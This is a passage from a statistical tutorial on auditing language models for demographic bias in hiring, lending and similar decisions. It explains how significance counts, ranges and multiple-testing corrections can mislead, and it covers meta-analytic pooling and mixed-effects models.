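The effects of language cancelled out the most when averaged over models. Average refusal rates across the 24 models differed by at most 5 points between the eight languages within any type of request. But individual models refused much more in some languages than in others, and the odds ratio between a model's most and least refused language was 1.5 to 2.0 times what chance would produce, depending on the type of request. The models differed in which languages they refused most, so the averages concealed most of the effect that a user of any one model would encounter.

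Neither measure shows how often answers change. A split of 3 to 1 and a split of 300 to 100 both give 0.5, whether the audit contained 500 requests or 50,000. Auditors who use the fraction should also report the flip rate.

### Ranges over several groups

When there are more than two groups, auditors often report the *range*, which is the highest group's result minus the lowest group's. The range doesn't show which group had the highest or lowest result, and it grows with the number of groups even if the model treats them all alike.

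Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) proved this in *AgentFairBench* after making the mistake themselves. In an early draft, they compared the range of scores over six groups with the difference between two runs of the same input. The range was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this as evidence of substantial bias.

The proof starts from k scores that differ only through noise. Let F(x) be the probability that a score is at most x. A value x lies within the range unless all k scores are at or below it, which has probability F(x)ᵏ, or all are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))ᵏ. Adding up the remaining probability over all values of x gives the average length of the range:

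average range of k scores = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx.

With k = 2, this is the average difference between two runs. Adding a score can widen the range but never narrow it, so the average cannot fall as k increases. The table gives the values for normally distributed noise.

| Number of groups | Average range, in standard deviations of the noise | Compared with two runs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
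| 3 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.73 |

Even with no bias, the range across six groups is therefore 2.25 times the difference between two runs, which accounts for nearly all of the draft's 2.4. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves 10% of cases at random, its decisions will differ across six versions of a case 2.6 times as often as across two.

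Noise alone can produce a large range between groups. With 20 personas in each of six racial groups, as in the study by Alexander and colleagues, and a 50% chance of either action, the highest and lowest group rates would differ by about 28 percentage points on average even if there were no true difference. The researchers tested each range against simulated data in which all groups had the same rate, which accounts for this noise.

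### Wide spreads and consistent orders

Morla and colleagues measured bias among White, Black and Hispanic men and women. They wrote profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, and presented each profile under six kinds of name, one for each group. Four models (Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) returned a decision and a score, which ran from 0 to 100 in hiring and from 1 to 5 in lending and medical triage. The instructions came in five versions, from a plain request for a decision to a request to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. The main results cover 34 *cells*, each a combination of one model, one field and one version of the instructions.

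Their first statistic divides the average range by a *matched noise floor*, the range that noise alone would produce with the same number of groups. To estimate this floor, they ran each input two or three times, measured how much the scores for each profile varied between runs, and simulated the range of six scores with that much noise and no group effect. The ratio should be about 1 if the names make no difference. In a wider set of 40 cells, 32 had a ratio above 1 with the two-run comparison, but only ten did with the matched floor.

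This ratio can become very large when a model gives almost the same score every time, because the floor approaches zero. One Llama cell had a ratio of 17, and the researchers set it aside with five others like it. Eleven cells had intervals entirely below 1, which is suspicious because changing the names should not make a model vary less than repeating an identical input. The floor was probably too high in some of these cells, which would make a real bias harder to detect.

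Their second statistic, the *within-set randomization test*, tests whether the groups rank in a consistent order. It is a permutation test for more than two groups. For each profile separately, the auditor shuffles the six group labels among the six scores. The auditor then averages the scores under each label and compares the range of the six averages with the range under the real labels.

The test would be useless on the average range within profiles. Shuffling labels within a profile doesn't change its highest and lowest scores, so every shuffle would give the same average range and the p-value would always be 1.

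The range across groups on each profile and the difference between group averages can disagree because they respond to different patterns. If a different group scores highest on each profile, the ranges are wide but the group averages are almost equal. If one group scores two points lower on every profile and the noise is much larger than that, the ranges barely change but the averages differ. Both patterns occurred. The p-values in the table are corrected for the number of cells.

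| Model and instructions | Field | Range compared with matched floor | Randomization test, p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama, step-by-step reasoning | Hiring | 1.89 | 0.67 |
| Llama, may request more information | Lending | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| Sonnet, plain request | Hiring | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Llama, plain request | Hiring | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Fable, imagined debate | Hiring | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, imagined debate | Hiring | 0.90 | 0.042 |

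The first two cells have wide spreads but no consistent order, so they are poor evidence of bias towards any group. Their noise floors are also unstable, and the interval for the lending ratio runs from 1.22 to 13.83. The other four have a consistent order but ranges no wider than noise would produce. An auditor who used only the matched floor would have wrongly reported the first two cells.

In all four hiring cells, White men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest-scoring group. Sonnet's decisions under the plain request differed in the same direction, advancing 50.0% of the profiles with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names.

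The randomization test rejects only the hypothesis that all six labels are interchangeable, so it does not show which group is worst off. In two Haiku cells that narrowly missed significance, the lowest group was White men in one and Black men in the other. Each group also had only five names, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of the group from that of particular names.

To check the direction, Morla and colleagues split the hiring profiles into an original half and a newly written half, then ranked the groups in each half for each of the four models. White men's names came last in seven of the eight rankings. If the rankings were independent, this would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00002), since a given group would come last one time in six. But all four models were given the same profiles and names, so the researchers counted only the two halves as independent, which gives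 1/6 × 1/6, or p = 0.028. Even this overstates the evidence if they singled out White men only after seeing the results, because the probability that the same group, whichever it is, comes last in both halves is one in six.

### A reversal between models

Gao and colleagues built four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real US job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, their only model from 2023, favoured White-sounding names, while the estimates for all 13 later models favoured Black-sounding ones. A table of absolute gaps would have hidden this reversal. Of the 13 later estimates, seven were significant at the 1% level, two more were significant at the 5% level but not after correction for 14 tests, and four were not significant.

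Gender showed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results significantly favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no clear difference.

Thirteen gaps out of 13 in the same direction would give a sign-test p-value of 0.0002 if the gaps were independent, but they are not, because the models all judged the same candidates under the same names. The results are strong evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo and many later models lean in opposite directions on these applications. They are weaker evidence of a general change after 2023, because only one model is from the earlier period. The researchers suggest that newer training methods caused the reversal, but they cannot test this with their data.

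GPT-3.5 Turbo has a smaller gap than Llama 3.1 8B but favors one group more consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs, and its preference for White-sounding names in these pairs is 0.37 on the signed measure used by Martorell and colleagues. Llama did so in 3,643 pairs, and its gap implies a preference for Black-sounding names of about 0.20. Llama's gap is larger because it treats the candidates differently more often. A firm that switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to this Llama model would see its absolute gap rise from 2.12 to 3.01 points, but could tell only from the sign that the disadvantage had moved from Black applicants to White ones.

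## Counting significant scenarios and why the count misleads

Counting significant scenarios ranks Model Z as the most biased of the three invented models, although all its gaps are tiny. Besides the true gaps, the count depends on the number of fillings, the noise in the model's answers, the significance threshold and any correction for the number of tests. *An introduction to meta-analysis* (Viechtbauer, 2016) describes the result of a significance test as reflecting the size of the effect multiplied by the size of the study.

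### How many significant scenarios to expect

The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a true gap. If measured gaps vary normally around the true gap,

power = P(Z > 1.96 − true gap/SE) + P(Z < −1.96 − true gap/SE),

where SE is the standard error and Z is a standard normal variable. For a positive true gap, the second term is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, which is usually tiny.

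Suppose Model X has a true gap of 2.2 points in all ten scenarios. With a standard error of 1.5, each scenario's test has 31% power, so the auditor should expect about three significant scenarios. The table shows what would happen with more or fewer fillings.

| Number of fillings | Standard error | Power | Significant scenarios expected, of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A quarter as many | 3.0 | 11% | 1.1 |
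| As in the audit | 1.5 | 31% | 3.1 |
| Four times as many | 0.75 | 83% | 8.3 |

The model is equally biased in every row, but the number of biased scenarios an auditor would report rises from one with a small budget to eight with a large one.

The count also varies by chance. If the auditor repeated the audit of Model X with the same number of new fillings, the count would be anywhere from one to five about 92% of the time. Two models with counts of two and five could easily have the same bias.

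A test has an 80% chance of finding a significant result when the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 4.2 points for Model X. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) applies this calculation to a test of whether emotional narratives sway models' decisions. With 20 answers per condition, the test could reliably detect only differences of more than 40 percentage points, but it could detect a difference of 2.2 points when all 14,618 cases were combined.

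Sample size also affects significance in published audits. Morla and colleagues found four hiring cells significant with 24 profiles, none of which had been significant with the original twelve. Gao and colleagues found in their hiring audit that GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by only 1.92 points, less than Model X's average gap, but the result was highly significant because its interval was narrow, from 1.71 to 2.13.

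### Significant scenarios without any bias

If a model has no bias, each test still has a 5% chance of a significant result. With m independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95ᵐ,

which is 40% for ten scenarios and 97% for 70. An auditor who runs the 70 Tamkin scenarios on an unbiased model should expect three or four significant gaps, and could fill a headline with the most alarming one.

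An auditor can compare the count with what chance would produce. With ten independent scenarios, an unbiased model gives three or more significant gaps in only 1.2% of audits, so the counts for X and Y are good evidence that both models have some bias. Two significant gaps would be too few, since an unbiased model gives two or more in 8.6% of audits. With 70 scenarios, the auditor needs at least eight significant gaps to conclude that a model has some bias.

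As with the sign test, these figures change if the scenarios share names or instructions. In the extreme case, where all ten gaps have the same error, an unbiased model would produce ten significant gaps in 5% of audits and none in the rest. The average count is still 0.5, but a high count is much weaker evidence of bias.

The expected false positive rate can also be below 5%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used 280 tests to compare two ways of choosing among a model's repeated answers. By chance, about 14 p-values should have been below 0.05, but only five were. The two methods agreed on 98.5% of problems, so most tests had too few disagreements to reach significance.

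Audits of yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. With five flips or fewer, the exact McNemar test can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if every flip goes against the same group. If 70 scenarios had only a few flips each, a count of zero significant scenarios would therefore not be evidence for or against bias, and the flips added together might still all go against the same group.

### Vote counting

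Researchers once used the same kind of count to review many studies of one question. In *vote counting*, they sorted the studies by whether the effect was significantly positive, significantly negative or not significant, and took the largest category as the answer. An auditor who calls a model fair because "most scenarios showed no significant difference" is using this rule.

Hedges and Olkin showed in 1980 that when significant results are counted, "more evidence can lead to poorer decisions", as *Multivariate Meta-Analysis* (2008) puts it. Song and Tseng (2014), in *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis*, explain that as the number of studies grows, the share with significant results approaches the power of a single study. If that power is below the share required to conclude that an effect exists, adding studies makes the count more likely to miss a real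 effect.

The test for Model X has 31% power in each scenario, so a majority of its scenarios will rarely be significant. The chance that more than half are significant is 5.6% with ten scenarios and about 0.03% with 70. With 70 scenarios, an auditor using the majority rule has seven times as much evidence of a real bias but is almost certain to miss it. If the power were 83%, the majority rule would work and more scenarios would help.

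The mistake is requiring a majority of scenarios to be significant. An auditor could instead compare the count with the 5% expected by chance, and would then become more certain of X's bias as scenarios were added. With 70 scenarios, about 22 (31%) would be significant, far more than the eight this test requires. But the test would show only that some bias exists, not how large it is.

The textbook page *Why vote-counting is bad* illustrates the problem with three imaginary studies of ibuprofen and depression. All three estimate that the drug reduces symptoms by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, but only the largest study's result is significant. Vote counting therefore gives two votes for "no effect" and one against. A reader who started with the significant study would become less confident in the effect after counting the other two, even though their similar estimates should increase confidence.

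### The difference between significant and not significant

A count also invites readers to treat significant scenarios as biased and the others as fair. Model X's gap is 4.1 points on parole, which is significant, and 2.4 points on building permits, which is not. To find out whether the model is more biased on parole, the auditor has to test the difference between the two gaps. The difference is 1.7 points, and its standard error is

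√(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1,

so z is 0.8 and the p-value is 0.42. The data give no good reason to think that the two scenarios differ.

Gelman and Stern (2006) describe this mistake in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. It is a more serious problem than the arbitrariness of the 0.05 threshold. Gelman (2019), in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, compares a p-value of 0.2 (z = 1.28), which almost everyone ignores, with one of 0.005 (z = 2.81), which many researchers consider very strong evidence. If two identical experiments produced these p-values, the difference between their results would be only about 1.1 times its standard error.

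Auditors can make the same mistake when they compare models, groups or versions. If a gap is significant before a model update but not after it, the update may not have changed the gap at all. The auditor should test the change in the gap directly.

### Why significant gaps are too large

Model X's three significant gaps average 4.2 points, nearly twice its overall average of 2.2, largely because the significance test selects for large measured gaps. With a standard error of 1.5, a measured gap must be larger than 2.94 points to be significant, so a true gap of 2.2 can be significant only if noise exaggerates it by at least a third.

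The less data the auditor has, the worse the exaggeration becomes. The table again assumes a true gap of 2.2 points in every scenario.

| Standard error | Smallest significant gap | Average size of significant gaps | Compared with the true gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.0 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 3.3 times |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.8 times |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 times |

With the largest standard error, about 3% of the significant gaps would also have the wrong sign. Statisticians call the exaggeration of a gap's size a *Type M error* (M for magnitude). The blog Uncommon Ground warns against the common belief that a significant result is especially impressive when power was low. A small audit of Model X that reported only its significant scenarios would describe a bias of about 7 points in one scenario, when the true bias was 2.2 points in all ten.

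Selection can also make an ineffective remedy look effective. Suppose a developer sees the three significant scenarios, makes a change to the instructions that has no effect, and retests only those three. If the true gap is 2.2 points in each, the average measured gap will probably fall from 4.2 to around 2.2, and only about one of the three will be significant again. Retesting all ten scenarios would avoid this, because the full set was not chosen for its large gaps.

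Low power also increases the share of significant results that are false. Suppose that half of 70 scenarios have no gap and half have a gap of 2.2 points. About 14% of the significant scenarios would be false positives with a standard error of 1.5, and 31% with a standard error of 3. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021), a review of political science, raises this as its main worry about a literature where power was low and researchers had an incentive to publish significant findings.

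### Correcting for the number of tests

Researchers usually guard against false positives by requiring stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. These corrections differ in the kind of error they limit.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for ten scenarios it becomes 0.05/10 = 0.005. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent.

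The *Holm correction* gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9, the third with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg correction* allows some false positives but limits their expected share among the significant results, known as the *false discovery rate*, to 5%. For ten tests, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/10, and counts the first k results as significant. The 5% limit holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways.

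Model X's four smallest p-values illustrate the differences.

| Scenario | Gap | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Job offer | 4.6 | 0.0022 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Parole | 4.1 | 0.0063 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| Insurance claim | 3.9 | 0.0093 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| Building permit | 2.4 | 0.1096 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |

The last three columns are thresholds. Only the job offer is significant under Bonferroni. Holm gives the same result, because the p-value for parole is slightly above its threshold. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the first three scenarios are significant.

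A fourth method, *Benjamini-Yekutieli*, limits the false discovery rate no matter how the tests are related. It divides the Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests. The threshold for the job offer falls to 0.0017, and Model X has no significant scenarios left.

| Significant scenarios | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 3 | 3 | 10 |
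| Benjamini-Hochberg | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Holm | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Bonferroni | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 0 | 3 | 10 |

X and Y are tied under some corrections but not others, because Y's significant gaps are larger. For model Z, all ten scenarios remain significant even under the strictest correction. Corrections protect against mistaking noise for bias, and Z's gaps are real but very small.

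Corrections also reduce power. If Model X had a true gap of 2.2 points in every scenario, an average of 0.9 scenarios out of ten would be significant after a Bonferroni correction. If the auditor tested 70 similar scenarios instead, the significance threshold would fall to 0.0007 and only about two of the 70 would be significant. Testing more scenarios would reduce the significant share from 9% to 3%, even though the bias in each scenario had not changed.

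### Which tests belong together

Every correction depends on the *family*, the set of tests that the auditor corrects together. Suppose the auditor of Model X also compared two other groups with the reference group, for 30 tests in all. If all 30 form one family, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0017 and Model X's last significant scenario is no longer significant. If each group is its own family, that scenario stays significant. Treating each group as its own family suits a claim about that group, but a claim that "the model discriminates somewhere" requires correcting all 30 tests together.

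Morla and colleagues' audit shows how much this choice can matter. They had planned to correct over every cell they tested. After seeing the results, they noticed that some hiring cells appeared twice, once with the original twelve profiles and once with all 24. The plan would have counted some evidence twice, so they corrected over one version of each cell, a family of 34.

Four cells in this family were significant with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Six would have been significant under the plan's original wording. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction left three in the family of 34. The reason for changing the family is sound, but any change made after seeing the data gives researchers room to choose a convenient answer. Morla and colleagues therefore disclose the change and report all three counts.

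### From 2 to 11 significant cases out of 12

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) compared models by counting significant differences between groups. They had each model write personas for people of different genders, races and political views, then play each persona in four situations, such as deciding whether to evacuate before a flood. Three ways of grouping people and four situations make 12 cases per model, with 100 personas per group in each case. For each case, they calculated the range in choice rates across the groups and called it significant if it exceeded 95% of the ranges in simulations where all groups had the same rate.

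| Model | Significant cases, of 12 | Average range, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 2 | 6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 54.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of bias increased as OpenAI's models advanced. The jump after GPT-3 is too large to be noise, but the three later models show no clear trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o have the same average range, and their counts differ by one case. GPT-3's two significant cases could be due to chance, since 12 independent tests of an unbiased model would give at least two significant results in about 12% of audits. Its low count may also reflect how poorly it plays personas more than how fair it is, because Li and colleagues note that most GPT-3 personas responded in the same way whatever their details were.

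Each significant scenario adds one to the count, however large the range between groups. When about half the personas choose an option, a range of about 17 points across three groups, or 20 points across six, is enough for significance. In one of GPT-4o's significant scenarios, 99 of 100 Asian personas obeyed a request not to join a protest, while none of the Black or Native American personas did.

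The count can be low even when one case shows the largest possible difference. Li and colleagues also tested the models by describing what someone had done and asking which group the person most likely belonged to, with "unknown" as an option. GPT-4o showed a significant difference in only one of 12 cases, but in that case, about political views, it answered "politically liberal" all 500 times. Its average range of 8.3 points comes entirely from that case.

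### When "85% of tests" becomes "85% of the time"

The best-known count comes from Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They tested three *embedding models*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They put different names on 554 résumés from nine occupations and compared them with 571 job descriptions. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to it. They used a chi-square test to check whether the selected résumés were evenly divided between demographic groups.

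Three models and nine occupations give 27 tests. The abstract states that the models significantly favoured White-associated names "in 85.1% of cases". In the results section, a case is one test, so the figure is the percentage of tests that found a statistically significant preference for White-associated names. It does not mean that White applicants received 85% of the places, or that a White applicant would beat an equally qualified Black applicant 85% of the time.

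Many readers would take the count that way, especially from accounts written for the public. The University of Washington's press release *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) states that the models "favored white-associated names 85% of the time". Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* states that names common among White people "got top rankings 85 percent of the time". It also states that the models preferred men's names nearly 90% of the time, although the study found a significant preference for men in 51.9% of tests. The higher figure may come from subtracting the 11.1% of tests that favoured women from 100%, which would count every non-significant test as favouring men.

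Even the researchers' own summary blurs the distinction between test results and selection rates. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, write that men's and women's names "were selected at equal rates in only 37% of cases". The difference in those tests was not significant, but the rates need not have been equal. They also write that Black men's names were selected "0% of the time" compared with White men's. The models did not significantly favour Black men's names in any of the 27 tests, but they could still have selected many of them.

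The size of the preference matters because these tests could detect very small ones. For secondary school teachers, 20 résumés with 80 names each make 1,600 versions, so 160 were selected for each job description, or 8,320 across all 52. If the test treated these selections as independent, a split of 51.1% to 48.9% would be significant. They are not independent, because the 160 versions selected for one job description could all come from two résumés. The tests may therefore also overstate the evidence.

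The study reports that Black-associated names were favoured in 8.6% of the 27 tests, but 8.6% of 27 is 2.3, which is not a whole number of tests. The gender percentages do correspond to whole numbers of tests (14, 3 and 10).

The count in the same study depended heavily on the choice of names. In the main analysis, the White-associated names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the makeup of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan instead chose equally common names, the models favoured Black-associated names in 51.9% of tests and White-associated names in 22.2%. The headline result may therefore reflect a preference for familiar names as well as, or instead of, a preference for White applicants.

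### Are a third of the detected biases doubtful?

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences on models' decisions that the models leave out of their written reasoning. They had a language model propose details that might matter in an application, such as gender, religion or knowledge of Spanish. Another model then wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised the detail and one that removed or reversed it. The researchers gave both versions to seven models in hiring, lending and university admissions, and compared the decisions using McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. They kept the 52 biases that were statistically significant and where the model cited the detail in at most 30% of the flipped decisions.

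All 52 biases had already passed a test much stricter than the 5% level, so 95% intervals that matched the test should all exclude zero. Only 35 of the reported intervals (67%) do, because they come from a formula for two independent samples, which ignores that each application appears in both versions. The count therefore doesn't show that the other third of the biases are doubtful.

In hiring decisions by the model QwQ-32B, mentioning Spanish raised the approval rate by 4.0 points, with a p-value of 0.0000006 and a published interval from 0.3 to 7.7 points. A p-value that small implies a standard error of about 0.8 points and an interval from about 2.4 to 5.6, less than half as wide as the published one. The 67% is therefore the share of biases that remain significant under an unsuitable formula.

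The 52 results also include some biases more than once, because the language model often proposed the same detail in several forms, for example changing the pronouns in one and the first name in another. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women in hiring counts four times. An auditor who merged such results would report fewer biases from the same data.

The detected biases average 3.4 points. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their corrections suppress borderline results. That argument applies to the number of biases, but strict selection inflates their estimated sizes, because an estimate is more likely to pass when noise has made it larger. Stopping a test as soon as it becomes significant, as the researchers did to save money, inflates the estimates further.

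It is hard to know how large the exaggeration is. The researchers estimate that their typical tests had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4 to 5 points, which suggests low power to detect the average bias they found. But they assumed that 20% of pairs flip, and the actual rate was between 5% and 20%. Where fewer pairs flipped, the tests were more powerful and the exaggeration was smaller. The exaggeration is probably slight for a result as far beyond the threshold as the one for Spanish.

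### What counts are good for

Significance counts remain popular partly because they are easy to understand. A reader who has never heard of log-odds can follow "the model favoured the group in three of ten scenarios". A list of the significant scenarios also gives an auditor a reasonable place to start looking for causes.

Counting significant differences also doesn't require a common scale. Morla and colleagues refuse to average their results across fields because the scores for job applicants, borrowers and patients do not measure comparable harms. An auditor can still count the fields that show a significant difference. But comparing fields this way is fair only if the tests have similar power, which is unlikely when one field has twice as many cases as another, as hiring did in their audit.

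The best reason to count significant scenarios is that the count shows how widespread a bias is, which an average doesn't. A model with a gap of 22 points on loans and none elsewhere has the same average over ten scenarios as a model with a gap of 2.2 points in every scenario. The first model's bias is a serious problem for a lender but irrelevant to an employer, while the second model's bias affects both. If each gap has a standard error of 0.5 points, the first model would have one significant scenario, or occasionally two, and the second would have nearly ten.

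With the invented audit's standard error of 1.5 points, however, the expected counts would be about 1.5 and 3.1, too close to tell the two models apart reliably. When power is this low, the direction count often shows a widespread bias better. Neither count estimates how many scenarios are truly biased, because estimating that requires a model of how the true gaps vary.

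## Pooling scenarios and measuring how much they differ

Medical researchers who combine trials replaced vote counting with *meta-analysis*, which averages the estimated effects and measures how much they vary from trial to trial. An auditor can do the same with scenarios to estimate two quantities. The *pooled gap* is the average gap across scenarios, with an interval that reflects how scenarios differ. The *between-scenario spread* is the standard deviation of the gaps across scenarios after removing sampling noise.

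### Averaging the scenario gaps

The simplest pooled gap for k scenarios is the ordinary mean. Its standard error comes from the standard deviation s of the measured gaps:

standard error = s/√k.

With few scenarios, the interval needs a larger multiplier than 1.96. For ten scenarios it is 2.26, from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom.

Model X's gaps have a mean of 2.2 points and a standard deviation of 1.57. The standard error is 0.50, so the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 3.3. Model Y's gaps have a mean of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 3.33, which gives an interval from −2.4 to 2.4.

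This calculation doesn't use the standard errors of the individual gaps, because s already includes the sampling noise and the real differences between scenarios. But the calculation misses any error that all the scenarios share, such as a quirk of the names used in every scenario. If the shared error is typically one point, the auditor will still calculate a standard error of 0.50 for Model X, but the correct figure is √(0.50² + 1²), or 1.1.

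### The random-effects model

To separate real differences from noise, statisticians use a *random-effects model*:

measured gap in scenario i = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ,

where μ is the average true gap, uᵢ is the distance of scenario i's true gap from that average, and eᵢ is sampling error. The between-scenario spread, τ, is the standard deviation of the uᵢ. If every gap has the same standard error SE, a simple estimate is

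τ² = s² − SE².

For X this is 2.46 − 2.25 = 0.21, so the spread is about 0.5 points. For Y it is 11.07 − 2.25 = 8.82, so the spread is about 3.0. A negative result again counts as zero.

When the standard errors differ, the auditor weights each scenario by

wᵢ = 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²).

The pooled gap is then Σwᵢgapᵢ/Σwᵢ, with a standard error of 1/√Σwᵢ. In the invented data the weights are equal, so this gives the same results as the simple average.

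Including τ² in the weights stops one large scenario from dominating the pooled gap, since testing more cases in one scenario provides little information about the others. If the auditor had tested Model Y on 25 times as many loan cases and measured the same gaps, the standard error for loans would have fallen from 1.5 to 0.3. Weighting by precision alone (1/SEᵢ²) would then give loans 74% of the weight and produce a pooled gap of 4.2 points. Including τ² in the weights, with τ = 3.0, would give loans 12% of the weight and produce a pooled gap of 0.1 points.

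Ten scenarios give only a rough estimate of the spread. The 95% interval is 0 to 2.4 points for X and 1.7 to 5.9 points for Y. If X's true spread were 2.4 points and the true gaps were normally distributed, about 18% of similar scenarios would have a gap against the group, even though all ten measured gaps are in its favour.

Meta-analysts often report two other measures of variation. One is a test of whether the gaps vary more than noise would explain, which gives a p-value of 0.36 for X and 0.000001 for Y. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's medical reviews, warn that the test often misses real variation when there are few studies. The other is I², the percentage of the variation in measured gaps that comes from real differences:

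I² = τ²/(τ² + SE²).

I² is 9% for X and 80% for Y, but it grows with the amount of data. With four times as many fillings and the same true spreads, it would be 27% and 94%. An auditor should therefore report the spread in percentage points.

The spread between scenarios also depends on the scale used to measure bias. When base rates vary widely, the auditor can pool the estimates in log-odds and convert the result to percentage points at a stated base rate.

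### The prediction interval

The interval around a pooled gap shows how precisely the auditor knows the average. Deeks and colleagues warn that readers often take it for the range of the individual effects. A *prediction interval* gives that range, by estimating where the true gap would lie in a new scenario similar to those tested:

pooled gap ± t × √(τ² + SE(pooled gap)²).

Here t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, which is 2.31 for ten scenarios.

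| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pooled gap | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.20 |
| 95% interval | 1.1 to 3.3 | −2.4 to 2.4 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Between-scenario spread | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.6 to 3.8 | −7.3 to 7.3 | 0.17 to 0.23 |

Deeks and colleagues use k − 1 degrees of freedom, which makes the prediction intervals slightly narrower, at 0.7 to 3.7 for X and −7.1 to 7.1 for Y.

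Model Z's gaps vary less than expected from their standard errors, so its estimated spread is zero. The formula s/√k would then probably give too small a standard error, so the table uses 0.05/√10, the value implied by the individual gaps' standard errors, with a multiplier of 1.96.

The prediction intervals show a difference between Models X and Y that the significance count does not. In a new scenario, Model X would probably favour the group by a few points, whereas Model Y could favour or disfavour it by as much as seven points. For results like Y's, Deeks and colleagues advise that quoting an average may mislead, because the direction of the bias is inconsistent.

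Adding scenarios narrows the interval for the average much more than it narrows the prediction interval. With 70 scenarios that varied as much as Y's do, the average would be known to within 0.8 points, but the prediction interval would still run from −6.0 to 6.0.

All of this assumes that the true gaps follow a normal distribution. Suppose a model favours the group by 22 points on loans and treats everyone equally in nine other scenarios. With Model X's standard error, the prediction interval would run from about −15 to 19, even though the model never disfavours the group. A plot of the individual gaps would show that loans are an outlier.

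### Mixed-effects models

An auditor can also estimate all these quantities in a single step, from the individual fillings instead of the scenario gaps. For one group and a reference group, a *mixed-effects model* is

log-odds = (β₀ + u₀ⱼ) + (β₁ + u₁ⱼ) × group + error,

where j is the scenario, and "group" is 1 for a member of the group and 0 for a member of the reference group. The *fixed effects*, β₀ and β₁, are the same in every scenario. The *random effects*, u₀ⱼ and u₁ⱼ, vary between scenarios. Some decisions are easier to approve than others, and u₀ⱼ absorbs that difference. The pooled gap, in log-odds, is β₁. The gap in scenario j is β₁ + u₁ⱼ, and the standard deviation of the u₁ⱼ is the between-scenario spread.

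Tamkin and colleagues fitted a larger version of this model to their 9,450 prompts. It has fixed effects for age, each gender and each race, and random effects for the 70 scenarios and the interaction of each scenario with each demographic variable. The estimated coefficient is called the "discrimination score". The fixed effect gives a group's average score, and the random effects give how far its score in each scenario departs from that average. For Claude 2.0, the score for Black people was positive in almost every scenario, and the score for older people was almost always negative or near zero, so the average described most scenarios reasonably well.

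Tamkin and colleagues' model has no interaction between race and gender, which they list as a limitation. It calculates a Black woman's score by adding the score for Black people to the score for women, so it could not detect a bias that affected only Black women.

The team also tried the simple method of calculating the difference in average log-odds for each scenario, averaging these differences and taking the standard error of the mean. The estimates and error bars were very similar to those from the mixed-effects model, because every scenario had the same complete set of fillings. A mixed-effects model is more useful when some scenarios have missing answers or far more cases than others.

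A common mistake is to include u₀ⱼ but leave out u₁ⱼ. The model then lets approval rates differ across scenarios but assumes that the gap is the same in every scenario. For Model Y, this would reduce the standard error of the pooled gap from 1.05 to about 0.5, and the interval would be less than half as wide as it should be.

### Partial pooling

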